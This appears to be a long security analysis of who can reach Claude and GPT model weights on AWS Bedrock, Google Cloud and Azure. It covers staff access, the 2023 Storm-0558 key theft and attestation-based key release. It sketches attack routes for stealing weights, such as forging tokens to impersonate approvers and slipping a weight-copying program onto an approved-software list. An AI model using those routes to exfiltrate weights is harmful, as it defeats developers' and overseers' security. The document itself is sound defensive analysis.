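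The items NCC assessed don't include accelerators, so it didn't check their memory or the links between them. Its finding that nobody can log in to a host should still be relevant to hosts with GPUs. The review also doesn't cover Mantle, which came more than two years later. In 2026 Wilson was still citing NCC's report as the independent review of Nitro, and no comparable outside review of Mantle appears to be public.

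Amazon has since done more work on the hypervisor layer, including the Nitro Isolation Engine, which launched in 2026 and comes with 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof. The proof shows, among other things, that information cannot pass between virtual machines without authorisation. This is much stronger evidence than interviews about the design, and it is directly relevant to an attacker who rents a virtual machine beside one that holds weights. The proof does not limit what the Bedrock team's software can do inside the virtual machine. If Amazon changes the engine, the new version will need a new proof.

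### Which protections apply to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2?

Customers' software can send requests to Bedrock at two web addresses, or endpoints, called bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. The names suggest that only the second uses Mantle, and Anthropic's documentation could strengthen that impression.

Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* promises zero operator access and says that "Anthropic personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure". It also says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are available only through bedrock-runtime. The guide to that endpoint, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, does not mention operator access. A reader might conclude that Anthropic's newest models run on an older, less protected system.

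However, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* (November 2026 version), the bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle endpoints both use "the same underlying Mantle inference engine". They differ in their features. For example, bedrock-runtime can route requests between regions, while bedrock-mantle can run web searches for the model.

An August version of AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* stated that all Bedrock models benefit from Mantle's zero operator access design. That sentence predates Fable 5.2 and is missing from the November version. But AWS still describes a single engine, and it recommends bedrock-runtime for most new applications. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 therefore very probably have the same protections as the Claude models on bedrock-mantle.

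Anthropic's statement uses "operator" differently from Amazon's. Amazon says the operators Mantle excludes include Amazon's own employees, while Anthropic's explanation mentions only Anthropic's employees. Keeping Anthropic's employees out protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can reach Claude's weights, because Anthropic has its own copies elsewhere. It also prevents Anthropic from logging in to check how Amazon protects the copies on Bedrock.

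### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's most advanced models reached Bedrock much later than Claude. OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview on April 28, and the models became generally available in June. GPT-5.6 followed in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Amazon (2026). OpenAI presented the partnership as a way for businesses to use its models through their existing security, purchasing and billing arrangements.

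OpenAI was already using Amazon as an infrastructure supplier, so Bedrock did not necessarily add a new company to those that could reach the weights. But it also gave Amazon control of the inference software.

Amazon says the GPT-5.6 models run on Bedrock's "next-generation inference engine", its usual description of Mantle, with "zero operator access at the chip". It does not explain the second phrase, which may mean only that employees cannot read data sent to an accelerator, as AWS claimed in 2024. Amazon's other assurances about OpenAI's models cover prompts and outputs, and it makes no separate promise about the weights.

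People can no longer tell from a product's name which company serves its model. Customers can set up ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, so their employees work in an OpenAI product while Amazon runs the inference.

Bedrock also carries models that developers consider too sensitive for general release. In August, Amazon began offering eligible customers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos 5.2. These restrictions control who may send requests to the models through Bedrock, not who could reach their weights.

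## Who can reach the weights on Google Cloud?

Google sells access to other developers' models through Vertex AI, which it renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, according to the news site Claw Times. Anthropic's software for calling Claude there still has "Vertex" in its name. Customers choose a model from a catalogue called Model Garden and send requests to Google's web addresses.

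Google runs the inference in the older of its two Claude services, so it is inside the weight boundary, as Amazon is on Bedrock. Google has published a lot about how it secures its production systems, but very little about how it stores and loads another company's weights.

### Two ways to buy Claude

Anthropic labels the first service "Google managed". Google operates it, sets the quotas and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also decides when to retire each model, so a model that Anthropic has withdrawn from its own API could stay on Google's machines longer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* groups this service with Bedrock as "partner-operated".

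The second service, "Anthropic managed", became generally available in October 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as the Claude API, "run by Anthropic and reached through your Google Cloud project". It is therefore a developer-run cloud service, like Claude Platform on AWS.

Google's hardware holds plaintext weights for both versions, since Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that inference for the Anthropic-managed version also "runs on Google Cloud". As on AWS, the versions differ in who controls the inference software. A customer who switches to the Anthropic-managed version does not narrow access to the weights, because Google keeps its copies to serve customers of the other version.

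*Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, by a Google vice-president (Gerstenhaber, 2026), calls the Google-managed version "in-boundary", meaning the boundary around customers' data. Google processes the prompts in that version, and Anthropic processes them in the other. The term could confuse readers, because Google is inside the boundary around the weights in both versions.

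### Where the weights are and who can log in

A project is Google Cloud's basic container for resources and permissions, roughly equivalent to an AWS account. Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published whose project holds Claude's weights in the Google-managed service. It is very unlikely to be the customer's, because Google Cloud describes the Claude models as "fully managed and serverless", meaning the customer sets up no machines and receives only permission to send requests. Google has to load the weights, add machines when demand rises and replace broken ones, so the serving copies are almost certainly in a project or internal system that Google controls. Anthropic may have a separate project for delivering new models, as developers did with the escrow accounts in Bedrock's older design, but this is a guess.

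The number of sites that hold the weights is also unclear. Customers can confine requests to a single region only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For newer models, they must use either a global endpoint, which sends each request to any region with spare capacity, or an endpoint covering the United States or the European Union. Google therefore presumably keeps copies of the newest models in both the United States and the European Union.

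In 2025 Google began letting customers buy licences for some developers' closed models and deploy them inside their own private networks, according to C# Corner's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI with Self-Deployable Proprietary Models in Your VPC*. This could let the customer reach the weights too, unless Google locks the customer's administrators out of the machines. Anthropic does not list this as a way to get Claude.

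Anthropic promises that its own personnel are kept out of the Bedrock service, but its guide to the Google-managed service contains no similar promise. Anthropic's employees probably have no routine login there either, but this is an inference from the fact that Google operates the service.

Google doesn't appear to claim, as Amazon does, that its staff have no technical means of access. In a 2025 version of its abuse-monitoring documentation, Google Cloud said that "authorized Google employees may assess the flagged prompts" sent to Google's own models. Permission to read flagged prompts doesn't imply permission to open model files, but it fits a general approach in which Google restricts and records its employees' access rather than removing it.

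### Google's controls on its own machines and staff

Google's internal controls apply across its production systems, so they should cover the machines that serve Claude. But Google describes them mainly as protection for users' data and does not explain how it applies them to a partner's weights.

The lowest-level control is Titan, a security chip that Google designs and installs in its servers. It is a hardware root of trust, which the rest of the machine relies on to establish that its software is genuine. According to Google's infrastructure security overview, the company checks cryptographic signatures on low-level software such as the firmware and operating system, and gives each machine an identity tied to its hardware and the software it started with. Other systems can withhold work or secrets from a machine that fails the checks. This should protect hosted weights from a supplier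 or technician who alters the firmware. But Google decides which firmware is acceptable, and it has not described any way for Anthropic to check the result on the machines that serve Claude.

Google also checks the programs that run on those machines. It runs most of its services on Borg, an internal system that assigns programs to machines. Before Borg starts a program, a control called Binary Authorization for Borg can check that Google's build system built the program from code that someone other than its author had reviewed. An engineer who wanted to release inference software that copied the weights would then have to deceive or recruit a reviewer. This is probably the most relevant of Google's controls for the Google-managed Claude service.

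The check's strength depends on its settings. Each service has its own policy, and Google can set the check to block a program that breaks the policy or only to raise an alert. Google also lets engineers bypass the check in an emergency, which leaves a record for later review. NCC Group found no equivalent emergency bypass in its study of Amazon's Nitro. Google has apparently not published which settings apply to the software that serves Claude, or even whether that software runs directly on Borg.

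The remaining controls limit what employees can do by hand. Google says it replaces manual administration with automated tools where possible, requires a second person's approval for some actions, and monitors staff who have administrative access. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Google engineers describe a goal of "zero touch" production, in which every change is made by automation, checked first by software, or made through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail. If Google applies this approach to a partner's model files, one employee should find it hard to copy them unnoticed.

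These three controls protect weights inside a Google-managed service as well as customers' own resources, but mainly against individuals, because Google writes the policies, employs the reviewers and keeps the logs. With the controls in place, a theft may require two or more employees instead of one, but no other company would need to be involved. There appears to be no public outside review of Borg's code checks comparable to NCC's report on Nitro.

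### Keys and access records

Google also sells tools that let customers restrict or monitor what Google does with their data. Customers use them for resources in their own projects. The last column of the table describes what each tool could do if Google extended it to a developer's weights in the Google-managed service.

| Tool | What the customer gets | Possible use for hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
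| Customer-managed encryption keys | Control of the key that encrypts stored data, usually inside Google's key service | The developer could disable the key and block further loading |
| Cloud External Key Manager | A key held outside Google, which Google must ask to use | Google's storage and key staff could not decrypt the stored file by themselves |
| Key Access Justifications | A stated reason with each request to use a key, and the power to refuse | The developer could reject any request unrelated to normal loading |
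| Access Transparency | A log of Google employees' access to the customer's content | The developer might learn that an employee had opened the file |
| Access Approval | The power to approve or refuse such access beforehand | The developer could refuse most requests from staff |

No public document appears to offer a model developer any of these for weights that Google serves. 金融界's *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (2026) reports that Google offers customer-managed keys with its managed Claude service, but the customer there is the business that buys Claude. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, customers' keys can also protect their tuning jobs for Gemini 3 models and the tuned models that result. A bank could therefore control the key to its own tuned version of Gemini without controlling the key to Claude.

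The same goes for the access rules and network perimeters that Google advertises with Claude. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud expands Claude support on Agent Platform*, reports that customers can apply the policies and logging they already use elsewhere on Google Cloud. These controls determine which of a customer's employees and programs can call the model, but they don't affect which Google employees can reach the machine running it.

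Anthropic may have privately negotiated similar controls. It is also a large Google Cloud customer, so it can presumably use some of these tools on projects it owns, including any that support the Anthropic-managed service.

Even an external key would give limited protection, because each approved request would still leave the weights in plaintext on Google's machines. Google's systems also supply the stated reason for each request, so Anthropic would have to trust that a request labelled as routine loading was labelled correctly.

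### The 2024 flaw in customers' tuned models

In November 2024, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks published *ModeLeak*, which describes two weaknesses in what was then Vertex AI. One let a person with limited permissions in a customer's project gain wider access to the project's data. The other let an attacker copy other tuned models in a project if the customer uploaded and deployed a model that the attacker had tampered with. The researchers reported both weaknesses to Google, which fixed them before publication.

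The files stolen in the researchers' test included adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. An adapter may reveal something about a company's private training data, but it won't run without the base model. The attack also started inside the customer's project, where the customer's code and tuned models shared an environment.

Customers of a hosted model such as Claude, by contrast, send it text, cannot load their own code onto its servers and, as far as anyone outside Google can tell, have no copy of its weights in their projects. The finding therefore doesn't show that hosted frontier weights were reachable, but it is a reason to want more detail about the permissions on Google's side, because it shows that permissions on the platform had been broader than customers expected.

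### A host that makes a rival model

Google trains and serves its own model, Gemini, which competes directly with the models it hosts for Anthropic and other rivals. In the autumn of 2026, Google added xAI's Grok 4.7 and three of Meta's Muse models to the catalogue.

Google has apparently not published a rule separating the cloud staff who host other developers' models from the teams that build Gemini. Its general controls should still apply, so a Gemini researcher who wanted to open a Claude model file would need individual permission, and Google could block the attempt or at least record it. A developer might also want separate administrators, managers who aren't responsible for Gemini's success, and an outside auditor to confirm both. Google may already do some of this, or have promised it to Anthropic by contract.

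The two businesses overlap commercially. Gerstenhaber, who announced the Anthropic-managed Claude service, is vice-president of product management for Gemini at Google Cloud. A product manager has no obvious need for access to weights, so this is only weak evidence that the engineering teams overlap too.

Access to the inference software could also let a rival learn useful details about a model without copying its weights. Engineers usually need to know a model's architecture to run it efficiently, and they can see how much memory and computing power it uses. Google could reduce this risk by dedicating a small team to each partner, or the developer could supply finished software that hides some of the details. Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have described how it handles this risk.

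Like Anthropic's other hosts, Google has strong commercial reasons not to abuse its position, and it would probably lose every other developer's business if it were caught. Those incentives are strongest for the company's leaders. An employee who hopes to sell a model or take it to a new employer has less to lose from the damage to Google.

### OpenAI's models

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI and Google announced that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden. Microsoft had made this possible in April by agreeing to let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Access was by invitation, and customers could use the models only for development and internal testing.

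The service was still small a month later. In *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026), an OpenAI executive said the company was starting on Google "with a few pilots with a few customers". Haranas also mentions OpenAI models that customers can deploy themselves on Google's platform. These are presumably the gpt-oss models, which Google has supported since 2025 and whose weights don't need protecting because anyone can download them.

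Google says the frontier models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, but Digital Matters points out that neither Google nor OpenAI has said who runs the serving software from day to day. "Dedicated" could equally mean that Google runs the machines only for OpenAI's models or that Google reserves them for OpenAI's engineers to run, much as Anthropic runs its own managed service on Google Cloud.

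The first reading seems somewhat more likely. Customers call the models through Google's APIs, and Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* that Google Cloud processes the requests developers send from Codex. Google also makes the promises about data, including one not to train foundation models on customers' prompts or the models' answers. That promise protects customers and doesn't address what Google's staff may learn from OpenAI's weights. OpenAI's software could still be running behind Google's gateway.

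As with Bedrock, the launch probably didn't give a new company potential access to the weights, since Google was already one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers. But it may have given Google control of the inference software. Google plans to add confidential computing to the service, but had not said by the October launch whether this would protect the weights as well as customers' prompts.

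## Who can reach the weights on Microsoft Azure?

Microsoft sells AI models through Microsoft Foundry, a catalogue within its Azure cloud. The catalogue includes OpenAI's GPT models, which Microsoft runs itself, and Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic runs. Microsoft is inside the weight boundary whenever either company's models run on its hardware, though it controls fewer layers for Claude.

In 2023, hackers used a stolen key to breach Microsoft's cloud and read the email of senior American officials. The breach is evidence of how the systems that guard AI models could fail, though it didn't involve any models.

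### One catalogue, several arrangements

Claude joined the catalogue in November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced a partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic described the original arrangement as a "commercial integration for billing and access through Azure". Customers paid through Microsoft, but Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. A second option, in which Claude runs on Azure, became generally available in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the models available under each option as of November 2026.

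| | OpenAI's models | Claude, "hosted on Azure" | Claude, "hosted on Anthropic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 or earlier | June 2026 | November 2025, at first as a preview |
| Who runs the inference | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who owns the hardware | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic or its suppliers, possibly including Microsoft |
| Data processor | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
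| Models | Those Microsoft sells directly | Seven Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | All 18 Claude models in the catalogue, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Under privacy law, the data processor is the company that handles prompts and answers on the customer's behalf. This role does not reliably indicate who can reach the weights. In the Azure-hosted option, for example, Anthropic is the data processor, but Microsoft owns the machines that hold Claude's weights.

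The catalogue also includes models from developers such as Meta and Mistral. The developers set the price and licence terms, but Microsoft hosts the models and is the data processor.

Microsoft's own support staff have found it confusing where partners' models run. In a post on Microsoft's forum, *Data Privacy and Security for Partner Models vs Direct from Azure Models*, Sankar (2026) asked whether these models run in Azure. A Microsoft moderator replied that they do, adding only that Claude might handle prompts differently. But at the time, every Claude model in the catalogue ran on Anthropic's infrastructure.

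Some European customers prefer Microsoft to run the model. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. It also quotes an engineer who finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved. They are concerned about where prompts go and which company processes them, but the arrangement they prefer also gives Microsoft more control over the weights.

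### Claude on Azure hardware

In the Azure-hosted option, Claude runs on Nvidia's GB300 systems in Microsoft's data centres. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Azure infrastructure handles each request from its arrival until a GPU generates the answer. But Microsoft says "Anthropic operates the inference", which makes this a developer-run cloud service.

A customer sends requests to an Azure web address and proves its identity with a key or through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. Each response includes two tracking numbers that support teams can use to trace the request through both Anthropic's and Azure's systems. So Microsoft's software evidently passes requests to Anthropic's, which it can do without the weights.

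Microsoft can reach the weights because it controls the buildings, the servers, their firmware and any hypervisor, as it would if Anthropic simply rented the machines. Anthropic controls the inference software and its releases, and presumably the operating system and who may log in to it. Neither company appears to have published whether Anthropic rents virtual machines or whole physical ones, where it keeps the keys to the stored weights, or whether it can check the firmware.

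This division is much the same as in Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud. Amazon and Google also sell versions of Claude that they run themselves, but Foundry has no such version. Microsoft's engineers therefore have no obvious need to handle Claude's weights or to release the software that loads them. To reach the weights, a dishonest Microsoft engineer would have to go through the lower layers or break into Anthropic's accounts.

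### What "hosted on Anthropic" leaves open

The Anthropic-hosted option could still run Claude on Microsoft's machines, because the label only identifies the company that runs the infrastructure. Anthropic rents much of that infrastructure, and Microsoft is one of its suppliers. Under their November 2025 partnership, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity. Tech Wire Asia writes only that the Anthropic-hosted option "may" process data outside Azure.

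Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, are available in Foundry only through the Anthropic-hosted option. Engineering work and a shortage of machines could easily account for this, without any decision to keep the most valuable weights away from Microsoft. Anthropic says in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aims to offer the same models and features in both options over time. The Azure-hosted option also lacks several features, such as code execution, and InfoQ found customers complaining that they had to apply for capacity.

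### OpenAI models that Microsoft runs

For the OpenAI models it sells directly, Microsoft controls every layer from the building to the inference software, as Amazon does on Bedrock. It tells customers that these models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates and that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers.

In March 2025, Microsoft went further, writing that there is "no access to or from the model provider", even for close partners like OpenAI. It made this claim about all models hosted on Azure, more than a year before Anthropic began running Claude there, so the claim no longer holds for every model. For OpenAI's models, it means that OpenAI's staff, like Anthropic's on Bedrock, should have no way to log in to the serving machines, even to inspect how the host protects the weights.

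OpenAI also rents Azure machines for its own services, so Microsoft may hold the same weights both as OpenAI's cloud provider and as the operator of its own model service. The two roles could involve different groups of Microsoft employees, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology may give others access.

**Staff access.** Microsoft's controls on employees who work on its production systems include background checks, separate accounts, locked-down computers and physical sign-in devices, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Its "Just in Time" and "Just Enough Access" policies give employees only the permissions a task requires, and only while they need them. Google's approach is similar, as was Amazon's on Bedrock before it removed logins from its inference engine. Microsoft doesn't appear to claim that its staff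 have no technical means of reaching a serving machine.

Microsoft says that employees who review prompts for abuse can look up only specific requests and need a team manager's approval for access. It has not published an equivalent rule for employees who want to open a model file. If the same rule applies, the approver would be another Microsoft employee, possibly the requester's own boss, and OpenAI would have no chance to refuse.

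**Isolation.** Microsoft describes models as ordinary software running in Azure virtual machines, with no special power to break out of them. This assurance concerns protecting Azure from a malicious model, but the hypervisor that confines the model should also stop another tenant on the same machine from reading GPT's weights. It does not necessarily stop the host's administrators from reading them.

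Microsoft uses its own keys to encrypt the data that customers store in Foundry, and customers can add a key that they control. It says it encrypts customers' fine-tuned models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". A model has to be in plaintext while it runs, and Microsoft's wording is unusually frank about this. Microsoft doesn't appear to say who controls the keys to OpenAI's original weights.

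### The stolen signing key

When someone signs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, a short digital statement of who they are. The system signs the token with a secret signing key, and other services trust any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can sign tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had ties to the Chinese government, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which also describes the break-in. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

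The attack depended on two separate mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, also accepted it. The service's developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked whether a key was meant for consumers or organisations. The board found that the two mistakes together gave the hackers access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

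The hackers used the signing key to forge tokens, which Exchange Online accepted as proof that they were users with permission to read the emails. They didn't need to decrypt the emails, which a signing key can't do.

When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023, it had suggested that they found it in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that engineers use to work out why it crashed. In March 2024, it admitted that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that the key had left the secure signing system by mistake and the hackers had found it through an engineer's account they took over in 2021.

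### What the review board found

The board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It noted that the State Department had discovered the break-in before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that it paid extra for.

It also found that Microsoft's competitors already had protections that could have blocked or exposed the attack. Google had redesigned its identity system after a 2009 attack by a group that it later linked to Storm-0558. Where possible, Google records each token it issues in a database, so a forged token stands out because it has no record. One Microsoft key had covered every consumer account, whereas Amazon gives each user or role its own keys, and each signed request authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer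 to have a separate pair of keys.

The board learned about these protections mainly from meetings with the companies and did not test them, so its comparison depends partly on how the companies described their own systems. Its evidence about Microsoft's failures is much stronger, because Microsoft cooperated and an attack had exposed them.

### Could the same failure expose weights?

Storm-0558 stole email, and neither Microsoft nor the board reported that it reached any model weights. Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group had used the key only against Exchange Online. The board noted that the key could also have opened other applications that accepted it. Whether the group had taken other keys was unresolved.

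Stealing weights with a forged token would take several more steps. The system that stores the weights would have to accept the token, and the person or program named in it would need permission to read them. The thief would then have to copy perhaps a terabyte of data without anyone noticing, which is much harder than copying 60,000 emails.

But the intrusion shows how a shared identity system can undermine protections that seem separate. Suppose one system stores the encrypted weights, another holds the decryption key, and two employees must approve each use of that key. If all of these systems trust tokens signed by the same key, someone who steals that signing key could impersonate both approvers and the people with access to the file and the decryption key, and so would not need anyone's cooperation. Physical sign-in devices might not help, because a forged token can indicate that the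 person has already signed in.

The crash dump theory, which Microsoft never confirmed, is also relevant to weights because a snapshot of a crashed inference program could contain them in plaintext. A large model is less likely than a signing key to be moved out this way by accident because its file is far larger, but a snapshot might capture part of the model. Microsoft says it now prohibits staff from taking crash dumps out of the production environment.

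### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft revoked the stolen key, replaced others and fixed the checking error within weeks of the discovery. It announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. The table lists the main weaknesses from the intrusion alongside Microsoft's later work.

| Weakness in 2023 | Change | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| An old key still worked | Automatic replacement of signing keys | In place for Entra ID and consumer accounts by September 2024 |
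| The key may have left the secure system | Keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and signing software in confidential virtual machines | Consumer signing service moved by April 2025, and about 95% of Entra ID signing machines by November 2025 |
| A service checked tokens incorrectly | Standard software for checking them | Covers more than 94% of Microsoft's internal Entra ID tokens |
| One key covered too many accounts | Narrower keys | In place for "many key types" |
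| Logs could not show how the theft happened | Two-year storage of security logs | Six of seven main log categories meet the minimum |

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) and TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describe the changes to the signing keys. The remaining figures are from Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report.

These changes address the faults the board identified. Moving keys into tamper-resistant hardware is probably the most useful, because the hardware can sign tokens without releasing the key, so a crash dump should no longer contain it. But the percentages can make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. In 2023, the hackers needed only one important service that checked tokens badly. If standard software checks 94% of tokens, other software still checks the remaining 6%, and an attacker can look for a mistake there.

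Microsoft has also tightened control over its code, which could make it harder to slip a weight-copying function into the inference software. It requires a minimum number of approvers for code changes, and nearly all changes to production code include a check that a real person is present. Microsoft reports these measures for the company as a whole and doesn't say how they apply to the software that serves OpenAI's models.

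Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports 98.7% coverage for its work to stop login credentials from one part of its systems being used to enter another, up from about 94% in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If the initiative still had the 28 objectives Microsoft counted in 2025, about ten were further behind.

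All these figures come from Microsoft itself. The board criticised the company for leaving its mistaken crash dump explanation uncorrected for six months, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of its progress.

### Is Azure weaker than its rivals?

The strongest case against Azure concerns its identity system in 2023. Microsoft lacked protections that its competitors had already built, and it failed to notice the theft. A separate break-in, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, also troubled the board. A Russian group had read Microsoft staff's email and reached some of the company's source code and internal systems.

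A flaw found in 2025 suggests that the problem outlasted the early reforms. Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that he could have taken control of almost any organisation's Entra ID account by using undocumented tokens that let Microsoft's own services act on other people's behalf. The attack would have left no trace, according to SecurityWeek. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw, which received the highest possible severity score, and that nobody appears to have exploited it.

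Anthropic and OpenAI presumably use Entra ID to manage the machines they rent from Azure. An attacker who took over a developer's account there might have been able to fetch and decrypt its stored weights, even for models the developer runs itself.

There are still good reasons not to treat Azure as the weakest host today. The board compared identity systems but did not study hypervisors, data centre staff or how each cloud stores models. Microsoft has since adopted several of the protections the board recommended. Joyce (2024), a board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* soon after the review that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. Amazon and Google have not had a comparable public investigation of a major identity failure, so Microsoft's record may look worse partly because outsiders have examined it more closely.

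Amazon has made stronger public claims than Microsoft about what its own cloud staff can access, and has supported some of them with an outside review of Nitro. Microsoft's published controls look more like Google's.

Azure therefore probably had the weakest identity security of the three clouds in 2023, and it may still, but the evidence doesn't show that its machines are the easiest to steal a model from. Microsoft doesn't control the inference software for Claude, which is an advantage over Bedrock and Google's Claude service. OpenAI's models don't have that advantage when Microsoft runs them, so their protection depends more on Microsoft's internal controls.

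## Can encryption and attestation keep the cloud operator out?

In all the arrangements described so far, the developer relies on the host not to read the memory of its own machines. Confidential computing is meant to end that reliance. The hardware blocks the machine's owner from reading a program's memory, and a key system releases the key to the weights only after verifying what software the machine is running.

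Encryption and attestation can probably keep out a cloud's administrators, and anyone who steals their logins, if the developer controls the key and approves the software. They protect much less against an operator willing to tamper with its own servers. No service that sells Claude or GPT models through a cloud appears to have said publicly that it protects the weights this way.

### From storage to the accelerator

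A protected area where a program runs out of the host's reach is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It can be a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how encrypted weights get into one:

1. The developer builds and signs a machine image (the operating system and inference software), encrypts the weights, and writes a rule for releasing the key.
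2. The host sets up the firmware, switches on the GPU's confidential mode and starts the image. The hardware records fingerprints of the software as it loads.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns signed reports from its processor and GPU that include the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The verifier compares the reports with a list of approved software, firmware and settings.
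5. If everything matches, the key system sends the key to the confidential VM, which decrypts the weights and starts taking requests.

In the last step, the key that decrypts the weights travels over the host's own network. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed report. The key system uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so the host can relay the encrypted key but only the enclave can decrypt it.

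The processor then encrypts the weights again to send them to the GPU. On Nvidia's recent multi-GPU machines, the hardware also encrypts traffic between GPUs. Inside the GPU, the weights are in plaintext. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that hardware access controls, rather than encryption, stop the host from reading the GPU's protected memory.

The developer has to trust somebody at almost every step.

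| Step | What could expose the weights | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Building the software | A hidden function that copies the weights | Whoever writes, reviews and builds it |
| Starting the machine | Altered software, if the later checks miss it | The host, but only to keep the service available |
| Reporting what it runs | A forged report | The makers of the processor and GPU |
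| Checking the report | A verifier that accepts the wrong software | Whoever runs the verifier and keeps the approved list |
| Releasing the key | A rule that allows other machines to have it | Whoever runs the key system or can edit the rule |
| Running the model | A flaw in the software or the hardware | The software's authors and the chip makers |

### Why the approved list matters as much as the encryption

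If a cloud operator maintains the list of approved software, as Amazon may do on Bedrock, it can add a program that copies the weights. The hardware would report the program accurately, the verifier would match it to the list, and the key system would release the key, giving the operator the weights without breaking any encryption. The operator could get the same result by running a verifier that accepts false reports, or by editing the rule for releasing the key.

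Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that every party be able to audit the enclave program's source code. The model owner and the service provider can share the code privately or publish it. The parties also need to know that the compiled program matches the code they read. The most direct method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical. Otherwise, they can analyse the compiled program or use one that a trusted third party has built and checked.

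The paper recommends making the enclave program a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets of its own and as little outside code as possible. The same program could then serve many models and would rarely need to change, so auditing it would remain manageable.

If a developer retires an enclave program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw. The paper calls this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Running a program in debugging mode is similarly dangerous, because an attacker may be able to watch it decrypt the weights.

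The main obstacle to using confidential computing to keep Amazon out of the weights on Bedrock is that Amazon writes the software that handles them. Mantle already uses NitroTPM to attest that software, but keeping Amazon out would also require Anthropic or OpenAI to approve each release before it could receive the key. Amazon would have to show its inference code to a company that also competes with it, and wait for approval before fixing an urgent fault. Google and Microsoft would face the same problem with the models they run for other developers.

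The problem is smaller when Anthropic itself runs Claude on a cloud's machines, because Anthropic already writes and releases the inference software. It would still need the hardware's attestation reports and control of the encryption key, but it wouldn't need to audit a partner's code for every update.

### Who should hold the key?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key system. The most convenient is the cloud's own key service, under the developer's account, since it may already be able to check reports from the cloud's enclaves. But the cloud can use keys held in its own service, so the developer has to trust the cloud again, however well the enclave works.

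The second option is for the developer to run the key system on its own machine, perhaps in a different cloud. The host can then no longer edit the policy, but the developer has to do some difficult engineering to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network, and check attestation reports without mistakes. If the check has a flaw, an attacker might get the key with a false report.

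The third option is to run the key system inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to the paper, RAND's top two security levels effectively require this. This is hard with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage, so the key system would have to keep running to preserve the key.

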